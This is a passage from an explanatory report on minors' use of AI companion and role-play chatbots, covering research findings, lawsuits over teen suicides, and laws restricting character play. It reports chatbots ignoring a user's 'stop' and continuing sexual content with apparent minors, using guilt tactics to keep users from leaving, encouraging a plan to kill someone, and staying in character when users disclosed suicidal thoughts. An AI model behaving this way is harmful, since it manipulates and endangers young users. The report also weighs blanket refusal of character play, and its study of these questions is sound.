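A third of the teenagers chose at least one of these, so fewer than half of those who had tried a companion reported any social use. A larger group, 46%, thought of companions as tools or programs.

The role play is often a form of fan fiction, in which people write new stories about characters from existing books, films or games. On Character.AI, a teenager writes one character's part while a language model writes the others, so the plot can surprise her.

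Rehearsal is a more practical use of role play. A teenager might practice an apology, or telling a classmate that he likes him, before doing it in person.

Young people seem to be turning to chatbots for comfort more often. The Washington Times (2026) reports a RAND Corporation survey in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year before. Young adults raised the earlier average, with a rate of 22.2% among those aged 18 to 21 and below 13.1% among those aged 12 to 17, according to PsyPost's *One in eight US adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots*.

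Some popular romantic characters on Character.AI are violent or controlling. When Bhat (2025), in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, searched the site for "boyfriend", the most popular results included "Murderer Boyfriend" and "Aggressive, possessive boyfriend", each with millions of interactions. Readers of gothic novels have long enjoyed dangerous lovers too, but a chatbot character can address the user by name.

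### Losing control of the story

An adventure can also turn into a romance when the user doesn't want it to. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, collected accounts of this from Reddit. They searched 895,600 posts in 260 communities for words that suggested attachment, distress or overuse, and had a language model pick out posts probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. They analysed 17,053 short extracts from 3,930 posts.

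One user set up a character as a parent, but the chatbot kept making the relationship sexual. Others asked for comfort and got sexual advances. Some said the character continued after they told it to stop or said they were underage. A few took back control by rewriting the character's messages. Chatbots also ignored the gender, pronouns or sexual orientation that users had given a character.

This may happen because a language model continues a story in a direction that its training and instructions make likely, which may be romance in a scene between two affectionate characters. The word "stop" could also be either a line of dialogue or a request from the person typing. Human players usually have a way to signal that they are stepping out of the story. Chatbots need to give users one too, and they should treat any refusal of sexual content as real.

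Nobody checked the posters' ages, and the search terms were more likely to find people with problems. The study therefore shows what can go wrong for users who are probably teenagers, but not how often it does. Ma and colleagues analysed Reddit discussions in which other Character.AI users described adjusting a character until it behaved as they wanted. Both accounts can be true, since users can often correct a story but have to notice the problem and fix it each time.

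Bhat surveyed 344 Character.AI users in January 2025 and found similar complaints. The answers described blurred boundaries or confusion about consent in 74.4% of cases, and extreme sexual role play or scenes that repeated a past trauma in 30.2%. In 77% of cases they described "loss of relational control", which here means compulsive use. One respondent had deleted the app three times and kept reinstalling it.

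These percentages are a poor guide to teenagers because Bhat did not ask anyone's age and recruited from two Reddit communities, one of them for people trying to recover from using the app. Bhat also worked alone when first sorting the answers into themes, and another reader might have sorted them differently.

The national surveys are better for judging how common bad experiences are, although their questions are vaguer. In Robb and Mann's survey, 34% of companion users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did, including 6% who said this happened frequently. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 17% of chatbot users aged 9 to 17 said a chatbot had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of these users had told a trusted adult about the most recent time it happened.

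### Roles that carry over into daily life

Some of the Reddit users said they were starting to behave like the characters they played, and one was uncomfortable with how far this had gone. Namvarpour and colleagues call this "identity bleed". Live-action role-players use "bleed" in much the same way, for feelings and habits that pass between player and character, so the experience does not depend on AI.

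A change in how users see themselves after role play with a chatbot is sometimes welcome. One user found it less awkward to try out different pronouns with a chatbot than with a person, and realised as a result that their assigned gender did not fit. Teenagers try on identities in many settings, and a role that changes how they see themselves may be useful to them. The worrying accounts describe changes that users had not chosen and did not like.

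Another user sometimes couldn't remember whether something had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. People make similar mistakes about dreams, and a single post can't show that chatbots cause more of them. But role play might be easier than a film to confuse with real conversations, because the user takes part in it for hours at a time through text messages. Researchers could test this by asking people weeks later where they had heard particular remarks.

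Users' feelings about chatbots also carried over into life outside the chats. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed unkind to the chatbot, despite knowing it wasn't real. Others grieved when an update changed a character's personality, and one described the character as dead. These posts are some of the closest evidence so far on how young people react to losing an AI persona.

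Namvarpour and colleagues attribute such reactions to what they call perceived reciprocity. A companion chatbot has a recognisable personality, as a film character does, but it also replies to what the user has just said and seems to remember their shared history. The researchers think these three features together can make a relationship feel mutual even to someone who knows the chatbot is software. Their explanation fits the posts, but they developed it from those posts and have not yet tested it on anything else.

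The clearest harm to some users was lost time. One gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with other people, and another kept using the chatbot instead of revising just before exams. A third did well in difficult classes but spent the lessons thinking about the chatbot, so a parent would not have noticed the problem from the student's grades.

### Distress and which comes first

The largest study of AI use and distress among young people is an anonymous survey of 39,761 Ontario pupils in grades 4 to 12, roughly ages 9 to 18 (University of Ottawa, *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*). It ran from May 2025 to March 2026. About 21% of the pupils had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or advice about relationships. By the study's definition, 57.7% of this group had serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the rest. Those who had asked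 a chatbot also felt lonelier and less sure that they mattered to other people.

The rate of serious problems was therefore almost twice as high among pupils who had turned to AI. After Kamilla Bonnesen, Tracy Vaillancourt and colleagues adjusted for demographics, loneliness, the sense of mattering and the use of AI for schoolwork, the rate was 26% higher, so most of the original gap was associated with these other differences. However, adjusting for loneliness might have hidden part of the harm if chatbots made pupils lonelier and that loneliness then caused emotional problems.

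The whole gap could also arise without chatbots affecting anyone, because pupils who feel terrible have more reason to look for comfort than those who feel fine. The published percentages imply that about 35% of the pupils with serious problems had sought support from AI, compared with about 14% of the rest. The greater need for comfort could plausibly explain a difference of that size.

An experiment supports the idea that vulnerable teenagers are more drawn to such chatbots. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) had 284 young people aged 11 to 15, each with a parent, read two transcripts in which a chatbot responded to an everyday social problem. In one, it wrote warmly and in the first person. In the other, it said plainly that it wasn't human and kept to an informative tone. The young people more often preferred the warm version and rated it as more trustworthy and emotionally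 close, though no more helpful. It appealed especially to the socially and emotionally vulnerable. The young people only read transcripts, so the experiment can't show how using a warm chatbot would affect them.

The American surveys found similar links. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 data, 54% of children and teenagers who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. In the JED survey, pupils who used AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads research at JED, told NPR that the data can't show whether AI contributed to these problems or whether pupils already in distress turned to AI.

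Anne Maheux, whose team studied children's messages to AI apps, told NPR that preliminary data suggest struggling children seek out AI, which may then make their problems worse. If so, a fairly small effect could build up over months in the children who were struggling most at the start. Something else, such as bullying, could also cause both the distress and the chatbot use.

These studies provide even less evidence about character play, because none of them separated it from other ways of seeking support. A pupil in Ontario who asked ChatGPT how to make up with a friend counted the same as one who confided in an AI girlfriend every night.

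### Longer studies, mostly of adults

Studies that follow the same people over time can show whether loneliness or chatbot use changes first, but most have followed adults. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. When the researchers measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not reliably predict later changes in connection, but people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

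*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed a group closer in age to teenagers, questioning the students three times. Feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness later in the study, but it also predicted more anxiety about social situations, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried to separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students, but they could not get this stricter analysis to work. Some of the pattern may therefore exist because some students are generally more anxious than others.

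Randomised experiments are better than surveys at establishing cause. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 adults to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. The kind of conversation made no clear difference to loneliness or dependence, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this result, like a survey's, can't show that heavier use caused the worse outcomes. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano assigned adults to spend a short time each day either with a companion chatbot or on word games. After three weeks, the two groups' social health did not differ significantly.

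The result is mildly reassuring about light use by adults, but we can learn little from it about a 14-year-old who talks to a character for three hours a night and has never had a relationship with a person to compare it with. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of this research, treats dependence and the displacement of other activities as documented in some groups of users but not yet measured as causal effects across whole populations.

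Researchers could run a trial with teenagers who already use companion apps, offering a randomly chosen half help to cut down for two months and comparing the groups' sleep, loneliness and time with friends. This design wouldn't require giving the apps to minors who don't use them.

### Deaths and lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, including one from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that the product's design had made her son dependent on it, that characters had sexual conversations with him and presented themselves as real people, and that the service did not respond properly when he spoke of suicide.

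In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to go ahead. She declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy, so her decision did not establish that they were true.

Other families made related claims. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in 2023, alleged that she had told a character about her suicidal thoughts and that the app did not direct her to help. The family of a 17-year-old in Texas said he became isolated and violent after using Character.AI, and that a character had expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents.

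In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, without publishing the terms. Character.AI had already stopped offering open-ended chat to minors. Because these cases ended before trial, no jury decided whether a chatbot had caused a death.

Families have also sued over general assistants. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025, alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. In November, Brown University School of Public Health (2025) noted reports of seven further lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven users to delusions and suicide. Six of the seven concerned adults. ChatGPT usually has no persona, so banning character play would not have addressed these cases.

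Robb and Mann also mention an adult, a 19-year-old whose AI companion encouraged his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a British court sentenced him to nine years.

A suicide usually has several causes, and since a large share of teenagers now use chatbots, some who die will have used one whether or not it played any part. A handful of cases therefore can't establish how much chatbots change the risk, but their chat logs can be used to identify dangerous replies. If a child told a character about suicidal thoughts and the character stayed in its role, the reply was dangerous, even if nobody can know whether a better one would have saved the child. A company doesn't need proof that such a reply contributed to a death before changing how its characters respond.

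### Characters that make it hard to leave

When a user says goodbye, some companion chatbots try to stop them from leaving. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps in 2025. In roughly 40%, the chatbot used an emotional tactic such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at something the user would miss, or writing as though it were physically holding the user back.

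The team then tested these tactics in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased activity after people said goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The multiple is so high partly because people usually send very little after a plain goodbye, so even a few extra messages raise it a lot.

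The experiments did not include minors. Namvarpour and colleagues collected posts by teenagers that suggest young people meet the same behaviour. One user said a character acted upset whenever they said they would be away. It is unknown whether teenagers give in to this more than adults do. They may be less practised at ending a conversation with someone who objects, but they may also be quicker to find the objection ridiculous.

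A model playing a possessive boyfriend will tend to protest when a user says goodbye because possessive boyfriends in fiction do, so a clingy reply doesn't prove that anyone at the company wanted it. The company could still instruct every character to accept a goodbye, but it has less reason to if it earns more when users stay.

The company's part is clearer when users try to delete their accounts. Bhat reproduces a notice from Character.AI's deletion screen warning users that they would lose "the love that we shared" and "the memories we have together". This was the company's own notice, not a line that a model generated during a story. One of Bhat's respondents felt guilty about leaving because it seemed like abandoning someone.

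### Practice, comfort and creative writing

The evidence for the reported benefits is much the same in kind as the evidence for the harms. Robb and Mann found that 39% of companion users reported using social skills in real life that they had practised with AI, most often starting a conversation (18%), giving advice (14%) or expressing emotions (13%). Girls reported this more often than boys (45% against 34%).

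But when the same users chose up to three reasons for using companions, fewer than one in ten picked practising social skills. Some of the 39% may have recognised a skill on the list without setting out to practise it. The researchers did not test whether anyone's skills had improved. The Reddit user quoted earlier said practising gave them the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. A patient, agreeable chatbot might help other shy teenagers find the words too, but it gives much less practice in talking to someone who is bored, busy or annoyed.

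The teenagers who might most need to practise social skills seem more likely to use AI for it. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 47% of AI users who found it hard to make friends had used AI to practise conversations or social skills, compared with 37% of those who didn't find it hard at all. Most teenagers also don't seem to be giving up their friends. Among companion users in the 2025 survey, 80% spent more time with friends than with AI companions and 6% spent less. The 2025 figures include people who had tried a companion only once, so the pattern may be different among heavy users.

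Robb and Mann report that 31% of teenagers find conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with real friends. They asked all 1,060 teenagers, including the 28% who had never used a companion, so some of the answers were guesses.

Evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness comes mainly from adults. Bhat cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as a brief conversation with a person did. This short-term relief may bring no lasting benefit, and it could do harm if it replaces the effort of seeing people. Scientific American describes a Stanford study of students who used Replika, in which 3% credited the app with stopping their suicidal thoughts. The students were adults who judged the effect themselves, and people who found the app useless had probably stopped using it before the study.

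Comfort from a chatbot may still be better than what some teenagers would otherwise get. According to Brown University School of Public Health, nearly one in five American adolescents had a major depressive episode in the past year, and 40% of them received no mental health care. A chatbot can help by telling a teenager where to find care, but it often doesn't. Among the children and teenagers in the March 2026 survey who had discussed their feelings with AI, 39% said a chatbot had done this.

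Creative writing has the least evidence, although it may be the most natural use of a persona. Common Sense Media found that 75% of young AI users had used AI to make things, but that figure combines stories with images, videos, music and apps. Some Reddit users said fiction gave them enough distance to write about painful experiences, and one found it easier to describe panic through a scene than to explain it to someone. None of these studies compared stories teenagers wrote with AI to stories written without it. A model that supplies half the dialogue might help reluctant writers keep going, but it might also leave less for keen writers to invent.

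The same person can also report both help and harm. One of Bhat's respondents said that a character had kept them from hurting themselves on some nights, and that they were frightened by how much they needed something that wasn't real. Bhat's theme for such tensions covered 63.7% of respondents. It included both people whom the chatbot had helped to open up and people who had stopped trying to talk to anyone else, so the figure doesn't show which was more common.

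## Existing bans and limits on character play with minors

Companies and governments have responded to the deaths and lawsuits with rules about what AI may do with minors. The rules work in four ways:

- Some keep minors off a product, or out of its open-ended chat.
- Some bar companion features, such as claiming to have feelings or bringing up personal details from earlier conversations.
- Some bar certain content, such as romance or encouragement of self-harm, and leave other character play alone.
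- Some require reminders, breaks or parental controls.

One law can do several of these things. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) sorts bills into similar categories and counts nearly 126 in 37 American states this year.

Most of the rules are aimed at lasting AI friends, so a short game helps test how broadly they apply. An example is a 13-year-old asking an AI to play a pirate captain for ten minutes, in a story with buried treasure and no romance.

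| Rule | What it does | Does it forbid the pirate game? |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, since November 2025 | Keeps minors out of open-ended chat | Yes, but a guided story about pirates is allowed |
| OpenAI's under-18 principles | Bar or limit certain content | No, apart from violent scenes |
| Anthropic's minimum age | Keeps minors off its Claude app | Yes |
| Google's supervised accounts | Give parents control | No |
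| Meta's January 2026 suspension | Keeps teenagers away from its AI characters | Yes with a character, no with its assistant |
| New York S 9051, from January 2027 | Bars companion features and certain content | Yes, if read literally |
| New York's toy law, from early 2027 | Takes AI toys off sale | Yes, on a toy not yet sold |
| California SB 243, signed in 2025 | Requires reminders and limits sexual content | No |
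| California SB 1119, mainly from July 2027 | Bars some features and content, and sets time limits | Probably not |
| GUARD Act, a federal bill | Would keep minors off AI companions | Yes on a companion app, less clearly on an assistant |
| Australia's online safety codes | Bar certain content | No |
| Italy's AI law | Requires a parent's consent under 14 | No, if a parent agrees |

### What companies allow

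Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having "open-ended" chats with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit in stages, according to Fortune (2025).

Character.AI replaced open-ended chat for minors with Stories. *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat* quotes a company blog post that called Stories "a guided way to create and explore fiction." TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* explains that Stories are visual and that the user chooses how the characters and plot develop. A 13-year-old can therefore send a pirate to the island or back to the ship, but she can't say whatever she likes to him and get an answer. This makes it much harder for a child to confide in a persona, but it also leaves her fewer lines to invent.

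OpenAI's rules mainly concern content. In its December 2025 principles for users under 18, the company tells its models to treat teenagers as teenagers, "neither condescending to them nor treating them as adults". It lists "romantic or sexualized roleplay" among the subjects that need "extra care", along with self-harm, dangerous activities and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour. It also tells models to avoid violent role play in the first person, even when it isn't graphic, so ChatGPT can play a pirate captain but may have to leave out sword fights.

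Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18. Other companies can build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards, so a child may still talk to a character that runs on Claude. Google has let children under 13 use its Gemini assistant since 2025 if a parent sets up a supervised account. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 while it worked on a version with parental controls, but still let them use its general assistant.

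### New York's rule on characters

New York's S 9051 restricts characters more than any of the other laws do. The legislature passed it in June 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The law covers well more than companion chatbots. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that people talk or write to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That describes ChatGPT and a talking teddy bear as well as Character.AI. The law exempts customer service systems, businesses' internal systems, and tools that help with research, efficiency or technical problems and can't discuss anything else. It has no exception for games, stories or schools.

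The law bars companies from giving minors any of 12 "unsafe" features. One is output suggesting that the AI is a "real or fictional individual or character" that is human, is alive or has human emotions. Read literally, this rule forbids an AI from playing a pirate captain, who is a fictional human, or a dragon, which is alive.

The word "fictional" in the law makes it hard for a company to argue that a chatbot in an agreed game, like an actor, isn't suggesting anything about itself. That is a sensible view of pretence, but the word would be unnecessary if the law only banned claims to be a real person. A chatbot that narrates a pirate story without playing a pirate would be legally safer, and one that plays a ship's robot with no feelings might be too.

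Some of the other restrictions could also spoil the game. The AI may not imply that it has "an authority figure role with the user", which is awkward if it plays a captain and the child plays the crew. It may not flatter the child, or ask about her emotions unless she raises them. It also may not use personal information from an earlier session, so the captain could not bring up the hamster she mentioned the day before.

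Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the categories in New York's law are broadly worded or undefined. She asks where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The state attorney general can issue regulations, which could clarify whether short games count. The office also enforces the law and can seek up to $25,000 per violation, so a cautious company may drop characters for minors before any clarification comes.

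The law will affect adults too, because a company may offer the 12 features only after it has used an approved method to check that the user isn't a minor. Until it does, an adult in New York can't use its chatbot for character play either.

An older New York law has applied to AI companions since 5 November 2025. Flack Broadcasting reports that it requires operators to have a procedure for users in crisis. The law doesn't ban character play for users of any age.

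### New York's ban on AI toys

On 24 November 2026, New York Governor Hochul's office announced that she had signed a five-year ban on making, distributing or selling toys with built-in AI chatbots in the state. The ban covers stuffed animals, dolls, robots and similar toys that talk with children over an internet connection, according to the governor's office (quoted in TechSpot, *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots*, 2026). Hochul said some toys were "planting ideas" and engaging in explicit talk (Hughes, *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*, 2026).

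Sellers face penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. The ban starts 90 days after signing, so shops can still sell the toys this Christmas (Bot Mutiny, *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years*, 2026). During the ban, a task force will study how the toys affect children's development (MultiState, *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*). This could help fill the gap in research on AI toys, although the toys will be harder to study in New York homes once families there can no longer buy them.

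The ban applies to sales, so a family that already owns a Grem can keep it. But Grem also seems to meet S 9051's definition of a covered AI companion, which includes systems that use sound. If so, from January its maker will have to stop it from acting as a living character with any child in New York.

### California's reminders and time limits

California took a milder approach in SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. The law defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The full text (LegiScan, *CA SB243*, 2025) exempts a video game character that talks only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex.

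When a company knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 requires it to say that the user is talking to AI and to take reasonable measures against sexual content. At least every three hours, the chatbot must also remind the minor to take a break and say that it isn't human, so a short pretend game could end before the first reminder.

The same autumn, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors off any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations. Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill might unintentionally lead to a total ban for minors (California Legislature, 2025). The objection is reasonable, because engineers can't guarantee that a language model will never produce a particular kind of reply.

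Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The law that eventually passed was SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 with OpenAI's support.

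SB 1119 requires "reasonable measures" to prevent a chatbot from causing harm, but doesn't require the chatbot to be incapable of it. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the measures must address chatbots that express or simulate romantic interest in a child, encourage the child to rely on them for emotional support, claim a special relationship with the child, discourage breaks, or claim to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human".

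SB 1119 bans claims that the chatbot itself is human, and it doesn't mention fictional characters. A chatbot playing a pirate captain does say it is human, in a sense, but a company has a much better argument than in New York that a line in an agreed game doesn't count as such a claim. The exemption for video games also still applies.

SB 1119 restricts long friendships more than short games. These are the default settings for under-18s, which only a parent can change:

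- One session can last no more than an hour, and all chat with one company's companion chatbots no more than two hours a day.
- The chatbot can't send push notifications.
- It can't use earlier conversations in later ones. Users aged 16 or over may reopen a stored conversation if the company doesn't use it to build a profile of them.

A 16-year-old could therefore continue yesterday's voyage, while a 13-year-old would apparently have to start a new one unless a parent changed the setting.

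In the first half of 2027, California may require less protection for minors on companion chatbots than it does now, although companies will still need a procedure for suicidal users. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's specific duties towards minors, including the reminder every three hours. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, and SB 1119 sets no later date for the deletion, but most of its replacements start on 1 July 2027.

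The law also requires independent safety audits from 2029, but exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million until 2032. This exemption probably covers many of the smaller companion apps.

### Bills in Congress

The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would be a much broader ban than California's. As introduced, it would bar minors from using AI companions, make companies verify every user's age and require chatbots to say regularly that they aren't human. It defines a companion partly by whether its maker designed it to simulate friendship or other emotional interaction, so the ban would clearly cover a companion app but might not cover a general assistant that plays a pirate when asked.

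Other federal bills concentrate on content and parental controls. In June 2026 Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, which would set rules on safety, privacy and parents' powers (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A bill from Senators Kim and Husted would require safeguards for parents and ban romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). Neither description suggests a ban on other character play, such as a chatbot playing a pirate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes another proposal, the CHATBOT Act, arguing that it would force one model of parenting on every family (Mullin, *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, 2026).

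The House and Senate disagree about how strict to be. In August a Senate committee advanced four bills on chatbots and addictive design. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. None of these proposals seems to have become law by early December 2026.

The effect of these laws depends on which products they cover. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, found that technology companies, including Google, were trying to get state laws to exempt some of their main products. An exemption for general assistants would protect a game of pirates on ChatGPT or Gemini, but it would also exempt a teenager's nightly use of the same assistant as a friend.

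### Australia and Italy

Australia has regulated AI companions since March 2026, under codes its online safety regulator registered in 2025. Services must keep minors away from sexual conversations and from content that encourages self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, and those that allow such material must check users' ages. The codes do not restrict other character play.

Since October 2025, Italy has required children under 14 to have a parent's consent to use AI. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the maker of Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risk to minors. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million, finding among other things that the app had no effective age check.

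### How companies find out a user's age

The simplest age check is to ask users for their date of birth. A Welsh government guide for schools and families, on the site Hwb, says that Character.AI users in Wales must be at least 16 but type in their own date of birth and "can easily enter a fake age". When Character.AI announced its ban, it said it would also sort users into age groups, using its own software to estimate their ages and an outside company for further checks. OpenAI also estimates age from how people use ChatGPT, and lets adults whom it mistakes for teenagers prove their age.

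Estimating age from conversations is especially unreliable on a role-play service, because people there often write as someone else. The estimate may mistake a 15-year-old playing a ship's captain for an adult, or an adult playing a cabin boy for a minor.

New York's law will let companies accept a user's word about their age only if the user claims to be a minor. Companies must offer more than one way to prove age, including one that doesn't use a government identity document or that keeps the user anonymous, and must delete the data afterwards (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

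California instead relies on the age entered when someone sets up an account on a phone or tablet. The operating system or app store then sends each app the user's age bracket. This is convenient and needs no identity documents, but it may fail on shared family devices, where many younger children use AI, because an adult presumably set up the account on most of them. A company that can't determine a user's age this way must use another method specified in the law, and any company can choose to give all users the protections meant for children.

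The best public error rates are for software that estimates age from a photograph of a face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2024 that the most accurate software was off by about three years on average across a large set of photographs. Such software can usually tell a 9-year-old from a 30-year-old but often confuses a 16-year-old with an 18-year-old. Companies can ask anyone who looks under 25 for further proof of age, which stops more minors but inconveniences more adults.

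Character.AI and OpenAI do not seem to have published error rates for their age checks. Even a low rate would matter on a large service. If a check wrongly passed 5% of two million minors, 100,000 would get adult chat. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, considers age verification an ineffective idea borrowed from social media laws and prefers parental controls and targeted safeguards. But any rule that treats minors differently, including a targeted one, depends on knowing which users are minors.

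### What happened after Character.AI's ban

Child safety advocates praised Character.AI's decision, but it also raised doubts about how the company would identify minors (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025)). Some teenagers on Reddit were angry or disappointed, and a few of them also welcomed the ban because they thought they were addicted. Like the other Reddit evidence, these posts are a poor guide to how most users felt.

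There seems to be no published study of where the teenagers went after the ban, though some probably stayed. The company's 2026 bankruptcy sale, almost a year later, included data from more than 2.1 million minors' accounts, but an account may be unused, or its owner may have switched to Stories. Minors whom the company had mistaken for adults would not appear in that count.

Others had many alternatives. In the monitoring data that Maheux and colleagues collected before the ban, PolyBuzz already reached more young people than Character.AI did, and hundreds had talked to ChatGPT as a friend. A teenager who moved to a companion app with weaker safeguards might be worse off, while one who moved to ChatGPT might find that it played characters more cautiously.

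The same kind of data could show which of these happened, because monitoring apps record what each child uses. Researchers could follow Character.AI's young users from before November 2025 and see whether their total time with AI characters fell or just moved to other apps. Character.AI also phased in the ban country by country, starting with the United States, so young users in countries where it came later could briefly serve as a comparison group.

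## Whether blanket refusal of character play is justified

Under a blanket refusal, an AI system would decline to play any character, whether a pirate, a dragon, a shopkeeper or a ship's robot with no feelings, whenever it had reason to think the user was a minor. Even New York's new law, read literally, seems to allow the robot. The simplest argument against blanket refusal and the argument for it both wrongly treat a ten-minute game and a daily friendship as the same thing. The first starts from how healthy imaginary companions are, and the second from the risks of AI personas.

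### The argument from imaginary companions

Katherine Dee makes the case for permission in UnHerd (2025), a British opinion site. Dee calls AI companions a "natural extension" of imaginary friends, parasocial relationships and fandom. Fans have long written themselves into stories with characters they love, and Dee thinks a language model has merely taken over the part that another fan used to play. Applied to children, the argument runs:

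1. Imaginary companions are healthy.
2. AI personas are like imaginary companions.
3. So AI personas are healthy.

The first premise is nearly right. Imaginary companions are harmless for the great majority of children, but nobody has shown that they cause the strengths seen in children who have them. The argument therefore supports at most the conclusion that AI personas are mostly harmless, which would still be enough to reject blanket refusal.

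The problem is the second premise. A general resemblance is not enough, since a poisonous mushroom can look almost identical to an edible one. The persona would have to share whatever makes imaginary companions harmless. No study has identified what that is, but there are four plausible candidates: the child started the pretence and so knows that it is pretence; the child has to think up every line, so the play stops when the child gets tired; nobody earns money by prolonging the play; and nobody else keeps a record of it.

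When a child plays with an imaginary companion, the child starts the game, it ends by itself, no company earns money from extra minutes, and no software keeps a record. An AI friend sold by subscription may lack all four features. A dragon game that a child starts with an AI has the first and could be designed to have the other three. The comparison with imaginary companions therefore fails for AI personas in general, but it becomes more convincing as a game gets closer to what the child might have played alone.

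Dee accepts that companies' control over these characters is new, and ends by asking who profits from them. Dee responds to the death of Sewell Setzer by pointing out that obsessions with celebrities have also ended in suicide. This weakens Dee's argument, because it means that a resemblance to older one-sided bonds does not guarantee safety.

None of this shows that AI personas are harmful. Playmates, storybooks and a father's puppet also differ from an imaginary companion because someone other than the child supplies the words, and they do children no harm. A case for refusal needs evidence about AI personas themselves.

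### The argument for refusal

That case has four premises:

1. Children cannot reliably keep a persona in its place.
2. The bonds they form with personas are harmful.
3. Narrower limits fail in practice.
4. Little is lost by refusing, since children can pretend without AI.

If all four were true of every kind of character play, refusal would be the sensible rule.

### Whether children can keep a persona in its place

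Grindal, in *With AI, children risk learning to be human from a machine*, argues that preschoolers are much worse than teenagers at treating a persona as a character rather than as someone who knows and cares about them. They readily attribute feelings to objects, and they often can't say whether they saw something, imagined it or heard it from someone. Most can still tell an AI from a person, but Grindal, who heads the education division of the research organisation SRI, thinks this is because AI voices pause too long and sound slightly mechanical, both of which engineers can fix.

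Older children's better understanding may not protect them. The Reddit users whom Namvarpour and colleagues studied often knew that a chatbot was software but still felt guilty about it or grieved for it. One had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) cites a British survey in which 35% of children aged 9 to 17 said that talking to a chatbot felt like talking to a friend. Among children with special educational needs or certain health conditions, the figure was 50%.

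However, a conversation can feel like talking to a friend without the child mistaking the chatbot for one. The interviews about invisible friends suggest that young children keep track of what is pretend in their games. A defender of refusal can answer that a chatbot can harm a child who isn't mistaken about what it is. A teenager who stops seeing friends because of a chatbot has given it too large a place in her life, even if she knows it isn't a person.

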